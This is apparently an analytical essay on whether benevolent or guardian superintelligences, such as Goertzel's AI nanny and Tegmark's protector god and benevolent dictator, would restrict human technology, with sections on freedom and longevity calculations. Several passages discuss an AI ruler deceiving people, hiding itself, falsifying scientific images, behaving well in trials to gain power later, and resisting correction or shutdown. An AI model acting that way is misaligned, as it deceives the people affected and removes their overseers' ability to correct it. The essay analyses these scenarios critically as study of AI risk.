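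Restricting invention may also make the world more vulnerable, because defences are inventions too. Vaccines protect against engineered diseases, and settlements on other planets would protect humanity if Earth were ruined. Inventing can be compared to drawing from an urn of 100 balls, in which one black ball is a dangerous invention and another ball makes it harmless. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If they draw ten at a time, and an antidote in the same handful arrives soon enough, the chance of safety rises only to about 54.5 per cent. Drawing ten times as fast would help more against a danger that took years to do its damage, since a 20-year wait for the antidote would shrink to two years.

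A regulator that could tell in advance which inventions are dangerous and which protect against them would do much better than one that sped up or slowed down all research, because it could have the protective ones developed first. Human regulators often can't tell, and a clumsy ban on dangerous biology may also stop work on vaccines. A controlling superintelligence might be far better at telling them apart. The argument for speed is therefore weaker under a machine guardian than under a human one, unless the machine can't tell them apart either.

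### Goertzel's nanny

Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), starts from a similar fear and gives the job of prevention to a machine. The nanny would be more intelligent than people, "but not too dramatically so", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would connect to surveillance systems all over the world, online and in the streets. It would also control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve a fixed set of goals:

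- It has a strong inhibition against changing these goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, housing and computers.
- It must stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
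- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. People would use that time to work out how to build a vastly more intelligent machine that shared their values. He does not like the idea much. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and compares the nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary.

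The prohibition covers anything that threatens the nanny's other goals, without naming particular technologies, so its breadth depends on how the nanny interprets those goals. An engineered virus obviously threatens the goal of ending disease, and so does a new brand of cigarette, to a lesser degree. A faster motorcycle threatens the goal of ending involuntary death. Encryption that defeated the surveillance system would threaten every goal on the list. The rule about majorities would probably protect the motorcycle, because most people would object to a ban. It would give less protection to an invention that only a few people wanted, such as an experimental brain implant.

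However, the nanny would withhold much less than a gatekeeper. It has a duty to end disease and scarcity, so it would give people medicines and machines that they would otherwise have taken a long time to invent. They might well end up with more technology than they would have without a ruler, even though they could not develop everything they wanted.

### Five premises

Goertzel builds his case on five premises. Four of them are empirical, which means that evidence could show them to be false:

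1. People cannot practicably halt the rapid advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a far more intelligent machine with good results.

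The remaining premise is the value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, which is why the nanny has to be temporary.

Goertzel thinks all four empirical premises are likely, but none is secure. Hanson's missing data series counts directly against the claim that small groups keep getting more dangerous. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues challenges the claims about halting and monitoring technology, at least for AI, because large data centres are still easy to find. If human inspectors can do that job for a few decades, people have less need of a nanny, although the treaty would do nothing about viruses.

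The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the nanny would be less dangerous than the inventions it prevented. Goertzel accepts this in his reply to critics, where he grants that the project would carry risks and says the question is whether it is better than the alternatives.

### Judging an invention that the ruler does not understand

One of those critics asked how the nanny would recognize a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel replied that the nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees.

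The comparison is reassuring about most inventions, but not about AI. Chimpanzees have never built anything cleverer than a person, whereas the people under the nanny would already have built the nanny, which is cleverer than they are, and they might build another such machine. The nanny's best defence would be to stop the project long before there was a finished machine to understand. It could look for outward signs, such as large purchases of chips or a group of experts who suddenly stopped publishing. These signs would become less useful as the necessary computing got cheaper, and relying on them would also lead the nanny to suspect many innocent projects.

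Suppose that one invention in 10,000 would devastate civilization, and that the nanny recognizes a devastating invention 99.9 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 inventions it would ban about 101, and about 100 of those bans would be mistakes. People would still have 99 per cent of their inventions. But they could lose much more than 1 per cent of the value, because the inventions hardest to judge are likely to be the newest and strangest, and those may include the most valuable.

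Nature can also surprise anyone, however clever. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) opens with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers, who understood it better than anyone else alive, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Bostrom explains that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only one would add to the explosion, but the other did too. A nanny could make the same kind of mistake wherever nobody had yet taken the relevant measurement.

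It would have one large advantage over those designers because it could wait. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed them. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. He thinks they might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A nanny with no rivals could wait the ten years. It could also insist on small experiments first, which would have caught the error about lithium. Small experiments do not help with a danger like Teller's, because even the smallest possible test might cause the disaster.

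Delaying an invention does less harm when the ruler is temporary. If the nanny wrongly bans a safe invention, people can have it after the nanny changes its mind or leaves, whereas the damage from wrongly allowing a black ball can't be undone. This justifies a good deal of caution for 200 years. Under a permanent ruler, the same caution would do far more harm, because a mistaken ban could last forever.

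### Could anyone build one safely?

Goertzel believes that a nanny, which would hardly redesign itself, would be much easier to build than a machine that keeps its human-friendly values while redesigning itself repeatedly. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the futurist Alexey Turchin answers that Goertzel's nanny is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 work on the risks of superintelligence for the objection that such a nanny would raise all the same control problems. A machine smart enough to stop everyone who wants to build a dangerous AI can also stop people from correcting it.

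Goertzel is right that freezing the nanny's design removes one very hard problem, but the machine must still be given the right goals at the start. Many phrases in his list of goals need interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a death is "involuntary" if someone dies while climbing a mountain for fun. The nanny also has to predict what a majority would think of an action nobody has heard of. Goertzel calls the problem tough and says it has no perfect solution. He relies on the nanny's open-mindedness about its own errors, but admits that it might misinterpret that goal too.

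He also pictured an AI whose designers write down its goals explicitly. He concedes that an AI could be harder to turn into a nanny if its designers understood its workings poorly, as they might with a close copy of the human brain. Developers now train their strongest models instead of writing out the models' goals, so today's AI is closer to this harder case.

Other critics asked why the nanny would not drop its goals and become a selfish dictator. Goertzel answers that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. This fits the example of the machine that calculates pi, which has every reason to keep that goal. But a nanny with slightly wrong goals would protect them just as carefully. Goertzel is less convincing on the argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He says this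 argument applies mainly to machines that compete with equals, and that the nanny would have no equals. But the pi machine would have a use for more computers even without competitors.

Goertzel admits that installing the nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), a survey by Turchin and co-authors, also treats a world government as a requirement. But governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the planet could probably also agree on inspections that would make the machine less necessary. If one country tried it alone, others would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished.

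Rivals would also suspect the builders of adding a secret override that made the AI nanny obey only them. Goertzel suggests that builders would be afraid to add one, since others might capture and torture them for the password. He also recommends an open, international and democratic project. Openness is the better safeguard, because frightened rivals might torture even builders who had added no override.

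Turchin describes, but says he does not recommend, a plan that would avoid a superintelligent guardian. Its "AI police" would be a narrow system that gets its power from data and other resources rather than from general intelligence. It would look for unauthorized AI research and other global dangers. He expects that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would be most likely to build it. He also warns that trying to impose it could start a world war or lead to a corrupt and totalitarian world government.

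A narrow system would be easier to correct than a nanny, but it would lack much of what makes the nanny attractive. AI police could search for dangers that somebody had already described, but they would probably miss one that nobody had thought of, such as the magnesium sand. They also could not cure diseases while people waited for a safe superintelligence.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions* describes an alternative in which many AIs with different goals watch one another and together stop any that grows out of control, as an immune system stops a cancerous cell. A mistake in one AI's goals would then matter less. An inventor refused by one AI might also get permission from another, which would allow some good inventions that had been banned by mistake, but also some dangerous ones.

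### Would the nanny leave on time?

Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience. If the duty to hand over control is one of the nanny's final goals, it should protect that duty as firmly as the rest, and nobody would need to force the nanny out. The difficulty is how that duty fits with the other goals.

Somebody has to build the nanny's successor, an AI more intelligent than the nanny. But such an AI is also the invention that could most easily threaten the nanny's other goals, and the nanny must prevent inventions that threaten them. It would have to let people study these machines, and perhaps build weak ones, without letting anyone finish a strong one too soon. If its restrictions were very cautious, people might learn too little to have a safe successor ready in time.

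Goertzel suggests that people could then relaunch the nanny for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. One extension sounds sensible, but the same excuse would be available at the end of every term, especially if the nanny's caution had kept people ignorant. A nanny that kept strictly to the deadline could be worse, since it might hand the world to whatever more intelligent AI happened to exist.

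The nanny could also follow the rule literally while changing very little. The rule requires a more intelligent AI, so the nanny might build a slightly more intelligent version of itself with the same goals and hand control to it.

After two centuries of free medicine and no major wars, a strong majority of people could easily oppose the guardian's handover of control. Its inhibition against unpopular actions would then conflict with its duty to leave, and Goertzel does not say which should take priority.

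A timer that switched the nanny off would not solve this, because a machine with its own robot factories could replace the timer if doing so served its goals. People might get some evidence from a trial, such as putting a nanny in charge of biological laboratories for five years and seeing whether it gave up control at the end. Goertzel, too, thinks it is important to get a feel for a nanny before giving it much power. But behaving well in the trial would also help a machine whose goals required more power later. If somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the full launch, there would be no way to undo it, and Goertzel answers that objection with only the word "Oops."

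I would not stake much on the date alone.

### What a 200-year delay would cost

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. At that rate, a 200-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk by about one in five million, which almost any useful guardian would do. The chance that the guardian never gives up control matters far more. If that chance is 5 per cent, and a permanent guardian means permanent stagnation, the guardian has to remove more than five percentage points of other existential risk to be worth having.

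The calculation changes for someone who counts only the people alive now. Most of them would die during a 200-year wait unless medicine improved greatly. Bostrom takes up this point of view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

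(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

When Bostrom accounts for the launch becoming safer over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, so a 200-year pause looks far too long. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow research means that waiting achieves little.

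But these figures assume that people keep dying at about today's rate while they wait, and the nanny would have a duty to prevent that. Let *L* be life expectancy in years under the nanny, and let *y* be the chance that the launch kills everyone after a 200-year wait. With constant death rates, as in Bostrom's models, a person who waits can expect to live

*L* × (1 − *e*^(−200/*L*)) + *e*^(−200/*L*) × (1 − *y*) × 1,400 years.

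The part before the plus sign is the time they can expect to live under the nanny. The rest is their chance of surviving until the handover, multiplied by the years they can expect after it. The table assumes that *y* is 5 per cent.

| Life expectancy under the nanny | Chance of living to the handover | Launching now gives a longer life if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.7% | 96.5% |
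| 100 years | 14% | 81% |
| 400 years | 61% | 31% |
| 1,400 years | 87% | 4.3% |

With ordinary medicine, people alive now should accept almost any gamble rather than wait. If the nanny could keep them alive for centuries, they should wait unless an immediate launch was fairly safe. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how good the nanny's medicine is and how soon it arrives, since the old and the ill cannot wait 50 years.

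The table leaves out the danger of the nanny itself. If switching it on had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the limit in the 400-year row would rise from 31 to 38 per cent. The table also counts only length of life, although a successful superintelligence might make life much better as well as longer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead* (2026). But Bostrom warns in his preface to the online version that the paper omits other important factors. He also wrote in a reply to a reader that he would not endorse its point of view all things considered, though it might form part of a better one.

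A critic of Goertzel's fixed term pointed out that people might learn how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years and then have to wait another 180. Goertzel accepts this and recommends patience, since people would be alive and having a good time. But even with a life expectancy of 400 years, about 36 per cent of them would die during the wait. This delay would be easy to avoid, because his own rule requires the nanny to hand over control "within 200 years", which would seem to let it leave as soon as a safe successor was ready.

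## Benevolent rulers, hidden and open

Goertzel's AI nanny is supposed to give up control once people can manage without it. Tegmark describes two well-meaning AI rulers with no planned end to their rule, the protector god and the benevolent dictator. Both try to make people happy and know far more than people do. But people would have very different amounts of technology under each, because only the protector god hides.

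Tegmark explains the difference using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with basics such as food, shelter and safety. The benevolent dictator meets these basic needs flawlessly. The protector god pays more attention to people's sense of meaning and purpose, which Tegmark links to feeling in control of their own destiny. It hides its existence because people might lose that feeling if they knew a machine was looking after them.

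### How a hidden ruler limits technology

The protector god watches everything people do and helps in ways they do not notice. Tegmark suggests it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way people would dismiss as luck. It could also give someone the idea for a useful invention in a dream.

Even so, people would have much less technology than the ruler had discovered. If it handed over a machine that no human could have made, people would wonder who had made it. In Tegmark's scenario, they therefore get only technology that they can understand and, with subtle hints, reinvent. This resembles the understand-and-build rule, except that the ruler imposes it and people do not know it exists. He adds that the ruler might also impose a secret prohibition, slowing human progress to keep its own technology far enough ahead to escape detection.

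A protector god would have to withhold some technology to stay hidden, but it could withhold less than Tegmark suggests, because people often use things they do not understand. Doctors have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work. The protector god would only need each discovery to look like one that people could have made by accident. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had killed the bacteria in a dish he had left out, which led to penicillin. A protector god could arrange quite a few accidents like this before anyone became suspicious. It could not pass off a fusion reactor as an accident, because a reactor has thousands of parts that must fit together.

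The case for slowing people down is weaker. Tegmark himself says that hiding becomes easier as the AI's technology advances. If the ruler improves faster than people do, its lead grows without holding them back. The philosopher Adam Bales makes a related point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) about AI systems that seize power and do not care about human flourishing. Even these systems would lack a strong reason to control people outside what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where an AI can overpower people but still fears them or needs their labour. He adds that such a zone may not exist.

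But people may be able to detect a ruler they cannot harm. If the protector god had filled the world with tiny machines, as Tegmark imagines, people could discover them with better microscopes long before they could build weapons that threatened its rule. It could ban the microscopes, or let people build them and falsify the images. Falsifying the images would look less restrictive but might do more damage, since researchers would spend their careers explaining things that did not exist.

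The ruler's lead might also eventually stop growing. If there is a limit to what technology can do, the ruler would reach it first and people would slowly catch up. The ruler would then have to hold them back or let them discover that it exists. That could be thousands of years away, and a ruler that cared about people might decide by then that they could bear knowing. Until then, a far superior mind would have little need to slow human technology in general, though it might have to interfere early with a few scientific instruments.

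### One cure under two rulers

Suppose that a million people a year catch a disease that kills 99 per cent of them. The AI works out a cure today. Nobody alive could devise it, because it depends on biology that people would need 60 years to discover alone, or 20 with good hints. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate roughly how much harm hiding would do.

| Ruler | Who gets the cure, and when | Deaths before then |
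|---|---|---|
| None, or a gatekeeper | Whoever can obtain it from its human discoverers, after 60 years | About 60 million |
| Protector god | Whoever can obtain it from its human discoverers, after 20 years | About 20 million |
| Benevolent dictator | Everyone, after a year | About 1 million |

The protector god saves about 40 million people who would have died without a ruler, but lets about 19 million die who would have lived under the benevolent dictator. More would die after the discovery, because people would decide who got the medicine. Effective HIV drug combinations arrived in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still did not have them.

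The gap is wider for a cure so strange that no hint would lead people to it, because the protector god's subjects would never have it, while the dictator's would still have it within a year.

A hidden ruler could secretly cure some patients itself. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who knew of planned German submarine attacks but acted on only a fraction of them, so that the Germans would not guess that Britain had broken their code. In the example here, about 10,000 patients a year recover naturally, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 100. The ruler could therefore save an extra 100 people without anyone noticing that year. After 25 years it would have saved 2,500 people, while nearly 25 million others would have died. Those extra recoveries would be about five times the typical variation over that period. Chance would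 produce an excess that large less than once in a million times, so a careful statistician might well notice.

The ruler could prevent many of these deaths and still stay hidden by making the disease milder gradually. Scarlet fever killed many children in the nineteenth century but had become much milder before antibiotics arrived. If the protector god made its disease fade steadily over the 20 years, deaths would fall by half, to about 10 million, and doctors would probably credit better food or a change in the germ. This would work even for the cure that people could never discover, so they would be healthier without gaining the technology.

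Tegmark's wartime comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much suffering secrecy requires, at least for a single disease. The German navy knew its own plans and could look for a leak, but nobody knows how many people a disease would have killed. The ruler would find it harder to remove every misfortune secretly, because people would become suspicious if cancer, malaria and earthquakes all faded away in the same decade. Each secret rescue would also mislead scientists, since biologists would build theories on the assumption that the disease had declined naturally.

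Tegmark compares this with the old religious problem of why a good god would allow suffering. The protector god's answer is that people are happier overall when they feel free. For this to justify the 10 million deaths, the feeling would have to be worth a great deal to the survivors, since the dead get nothing from it. Feeling free would also have to matter more than being free. Someone who wants people to actually run the world, not just believe they do, would be deceived without getting what they want.

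### What an open ruler would still forbid

The benevolent dictator rules openly, so it can use everything it invents for people's benefit. It repairs their bodies with nanotechnology, moves them around the world at hypersonic speed, and has invented recreational drugs with no side effects. In return, everyone wears a bracelet or implant that can watch, sedate or execute them. Tegmark says most people there still approve of the arrangement.

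This scenario is the best counterexample to the idea that a controlling superintelligence means less technology. People would have far more technology than under a gatekeeper or a protector god, and probably more than they could ever produce themselves.

The dictator still bans everyone, everywhere, from harming other people, making weapons or trying to create a rival superintelligence. The ban on rivals would extend to powerful computers and brain implants, as it does under a gatekeeper. The ban on weapons would extend to peaceful technologies that could be used as weapons. For example, a rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and a machine that prints DNA for medicines could print a virus.

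However, the dictator can soften these bans in a way that a gatekeeper has no reason to. It can forbid people to own DNA printers while supplying the medicines itself. People would then lose no medical care, but they would no longer be free to invent in most of modern biology. A ruler can therefore increase the technology people use while reducing the technology they are free to develop, so judging whether it restricts them requires counting both.

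Other rules are local. The dictator divides Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including a knowledge sector, a party sector, a traditional sector where people live off the land and several religious ones. A local ban on some technology does less harm than a worldwide one because residents can move to a sector that allows it, and the AI teaches every child about this right. A singleton's bad rules normally reach every society, but the sectors partly restore the option of living beyond them. Moving can be painful, though. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality, and must choose between prison and leaving all their friends forever.

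The number of worldwide bans a benevolent ruler imposes depends on how it measures welfare. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots from another planet arrive in an ordinary town with orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They do all the work for free, but they also stop people from doing anything that might hurt them, including much of normal life. When people object too strongly, the robots operate on their brains to make them content. The robots' inventor, Sledge, built them after another of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed civilization on his planet. He tries to shut them down and fails, and after they operate on him he no longer remembers inventing them.

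The story shows how a goal that most people would applaud could lead a machine to prohibit nearly everything, though as fiction it cannot show that a real machine would do so. Almost any tool can injure someone, so a ruler that aimed only to prevent injuries would take away kitchen knives, while one that also aimed to preserve the pleasure of cooking would probably leave them. Tegmark's dictator bans few things because it has a subtle definition of human flourishing. Its builders would have had to get that definition right before switching it on, because they might have been unable to correct it later, as Sledge was with his machines.

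### Receiving technology and developing it

People might stop inventing things even if the AI banned very little. Tegmark thinks that human science would lose its point under the benevolent dictator, because the AI would already know the answers. Nobody would need to create anything to improve their lives, since they could ask the AI for it. People could still set themselves challenges, and in the knowledge sector they could choose not to hear certain beautiful ideas, for the joy of rediscovering them, but everyone would know that this was entertainment. Tegmark recalls a story by Julian Barnes in which a man in heaven gets everything he wants and, after a very long time, asks to stop existing.

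In his essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that stepped in whenever it saw a better outcome might leave people with very little to do, even if it forbade nothing. He points to judges, who follow earlier decisions even when they might be able to think of better ones, because people can plan their lives only if they know how the law will be applied. The law's purpose is to give people a predictable setting in which they can improve their own futures. A superintelligence could likewise improve the background conditions of life and then let people's choices decide what happened to them.

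A benevolent dictator could follow this advice by announcing which problems it would never solve. It might cure diseases at once but refuse to design spacecraft. Human engineers would then have real work, and they could rely on the AI not to publish a perfect design before they finished. But some people would die in spacecraft less safe than those the AI could have designed. The ruler could instead reserve only harmless subjects for people, such as pure mathematics, but then little would depend on human invention.

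Some people would not mind. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess. This is decent evidence that an activity can survive when a machine does it better. It is weaker evidence about engineering, which, unlike chess, people do mainly for its practical results.

People who receive such technology may not be developing it. One test is which of their machines they could repair, copy or improve if the ruler vanished. A village that receives a sealed box that makes clean water has better technology, but its engineering has not advanced. If the villagers learn how the box works and build a second one, they have developed something, even though the AI invented it first. The dictator offers an excellent education, so some of its subjects might pass this test, at least for the simpler machines. But most would have little reason to try, and their ability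 to manage without the dictator might fade.

By this test, the protector god's subjects develop more technology than the dictator's, even though they have less of it, because they have to do the work themselves. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing by a fire. If a hidden machine had sent him the dream, he would still have needed to know a lot of chemistry to recognize what it meant. But if such hints were more complete, less of the invention would be the dreamer's own.

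### Is a kind master still a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that life under a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster for human freedom even if it never harmed anyone. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, named for the old ideal of citizens without masters. It holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the weaker one's interests, as the weaker one understands them.

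A benevolent dictator that banned nothing and shared every invention would therefore still dominate people. Sparrow considers several ways out:

- The AI might interfere only for people's good. He replies that a dictator with good intentions is still a dictator.
- It might ask people what they want and do it. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.
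- Its builders might make it unable to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could, and wonders whether such a machine would really be an agent. Fixing its motives would also fix any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People could not do this with a superintelligence, and Sparrow expects they would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners. This could restrict technology without any bans. A chemist who did not know what the ruler might object to next year would have good reason to choose an uncontroversial research topic. Published rules like those Yudkowsky's judges provide would make such caution less necessary, although the ruler could still change them.

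The protector god creates a problem for the eyeball test, which works only if people have a fairly accurate sense of who holds power over them. Under a hidden ruler, everyone could look everyone else in the eye and feel free, but by Pettit's definition they would be as dominated as the dictator's subjects, and they would have even less chance to object.

### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, another philosopher, Morgan Luck (2024), takes Sparrow's argument seriously because it concerns the best case. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. So if even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, people have a strong reason not to build any superintelligence.

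Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God. This requires only a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, even if it never intervenes in the world. Such a being could interfere in people's choices, and they could not control or overthrow it, so it would fail the eyeball test even more badly than the AI. Sparrow cannot easily avoid this by saying that a machine that cannot want to do harm is not a real agent. A perfectly good God could not want to do evil either, and people do not usually conclude that God is not an agent. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, so those who would like God to exist have to reject one of its premises.

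Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He compares two futures. In both, people use technology from a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to destroy any alien civilization that might one day threaten their comforts. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

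He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximum freedom, meaning as much as possible while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right. Interference has drawbacks, so it would not be right to prevent every wrong. Luck would not want anyone to override a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but he would want someone to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children could not otherwise get the care and intimacy they need. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and does not claim that adults resemble children.

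Luck's comparison with God will not persuade everyone, because some people would be glad to learn that no all-powerful being was watching them. They can accept the parallel without changing their view. His two futures are more persuasive, but both contain a superintelligence. Sparrow wants people to avoid building one, and without its technology they might never be able to attack the galaxy. Comparing the two futures shows that domination can be better than an atrocity, but not that people should create the conditions for either.

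Luck says that a friendly superintelligence might be very bad, but that the loss of freedom would not make it bad if the AI were the right kind of ruler. He is not particularly confident that it would be. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. They disagree mainly about how much weight freedom deserves. In the disease example, Sparrow would have to say whether independence from any master is worth tens of millions of lives, and Luck would need to explain how people could tell, before it was too late, that they had built the right kind of ruler.

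His standard would at least keep prohibitions narrow. A ruler that counted every loss of freedom as a harm could ban a weapon that would wipe out other civilizations, but it would need a very good reason to ban motorcycles.

### Does powerful AI leave people powerless?

Sparrow's argument mainly concerns what a ruler could do to people, not what people could still do for themselves. Bales distinguishes "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from "power-to", the ability to do a wide range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses, but everyone's power-to can grow at once. If a researcher gets rich by curing cancer, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. It is therefore a mistake to infer that people must become powerless because AI will become powerful.

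Bales distinguishes three ways people might lose power: AI might dominate them, incapacitate them by leaving them unable to build good lives from day to day, or disenfranchise them by taking away humanity's influence over the course of civilization. The benevolent dictator's subjects are dominated and largely disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated, since they have excellent health and plenty to do. A protector god mostly lets people make their own decisions, so they have more illness to cope with and somewhat more influence, though it is hard to say how much more influence when the god can quietly reverse any decision it dislikes.

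Even an AI that didn't care about people might not need to restrict them much. Bales suggests that it could remove the threat from humanity by limiting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. It might also find that trade takes fewer resources than force. He is more worried about an AI with a "broadly-scoped" goal, which covers huge distances and long periods and can always be achieved a little more fully. Such an AI might see even slight human interference as a threat and might want every available resource. It could then incapacitate people without controlling them, by using up what they needed to live. In a milder outcome, AIs would settle the rest of the galaxy and people would keep Earth, where they might flourish but would have no say in most of what civilization did.

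These distinctions help explain why the benevolent dictator is an awkward case. Under such a ruler, people can lose control of their future and gain technology at the same time. Bales thinks the arguments for the most extreme losses of power remain speculative, and he leaves open how likely such losses are.

### What people would choose

A benevolent ruler might try to settle the matter by giving people what they would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This is roughly what Yudkowsky called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004.

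Growiec, the economist who doubted that a superintelligence would build a cleverer successor, believes these considered wishes would include keeping control. He observes that people generally try to control their surroundings. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all this, and he credits technological progress to that search. He concludes that surviving and controlling its own future will always be central to what humanity wants. Even a bloodless takeover by a kind machine could therefore be a dystopia, though Growiec says he cannot prove this conviction.

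If he is right, a machine ruling as a benevolent dictator could faithfully carry out humanity's considered wishes only by giving up power, or at least by giving people a way to remove it. The protector god would conflict with those wishes even more, because it gives people only the feeling of control when they want actual control.

But Growiec's evidence does not quite establish this. By his own account control is an instrumental goal, and people may seek it mainly because it helps them get food, safety and good health. A ruler that reliably supplied all of these would remove much of that reason, leaving only the desire for control for its own sake. Nobody knows how strong that desire is, and it probably varies a lot. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time.

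The Future of Life Institute's survey on Tegmark's twelve scenarios is a poor guide to what the public wants. The institute invited visitors to its website to choose among the scenarios, and published a running tally after 14,866 people had answered. Respondents chose to take part, and the survey accompanied Tegmark's book, so they were probably much more interested in AI than most people, and collecting more responses in the same way would not fix that.

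The descriptions may also have influenced the vote. The survey page links to Conn's one-sentence summaries, which say that most people under the benevolent dictator approve of it. The gatekeeper summary mentions that technological progress ends, but the protector god summary omits that people have less technology and that the ruler lets some of them suffer so that it can stay hidden. A voter who relied on these summaries would have compared the gatekeeper's drawbacks with the protector god's benefits.

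A national survey avoids the problem of volunteers from a single website, but the best-known one covered a different question. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so the choice of questions warrants some caution. The result also does not show what people would accept from a superintelligence that had been proven safe, or whether they would prefer to know that it was there.

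## Rulers who block technology to protect their power

A benevolent dictator bans weapons because they hurt people, but a selfish one would judge an invention by how it affects the ruler's wealth and power. Many human rulers have been selfish, and some rejected inventions that would have made their countries richer. This is puzzling at first, because a richer country pays more tax.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes this blocking to a "political replacement effect". An invention can make a country richer but also make its ruler easier to overthrow, and a ruler who loses power collects no tax. The winners could promise the ruler a generous pension out of the gains, but nothing would make them pay it once the ruler had fallen.

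### How the model works

Each round of the model runs in the same order:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which costs nothing and raises everyone's output.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace the ruler.
3. The citizens see that cost and decide whether to replace the ruler.
4. If they do, the new ruler decides whether to adopt the technology, and always does.
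5. Whoever is in power collects taxes.

Adopting the technology raises the ruler's income, and citizens are less inclined to remove someone who makes them richer. But it also reduces the advantages of being in office. Factories enrich merchants, who can spend the money on politics. Change also makes it harder to predict where unrest will occur. A king with 100 battalions and ten provinces, two of them rebellious, can send 50 battalions to each of those two. If industry creates new winners and losers everywhere, he may have to keep ten battalions in each province.

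Let *α* be the number by which the technology multiplies output, and let *μ* measure the ruler's advantage over challengers after adopting it. If the ruler blocks the technology, the advantage is *γμ*, where *γ* is at least 1. The ruler's chance of staying in power is then ½ + *μ* after adopting and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) after blocking, with 0 and 1 as the limits. The subtraction appears because citizens resent missing the extra output. The ruler blocks when

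½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) > *α* × (½ + *μ*).

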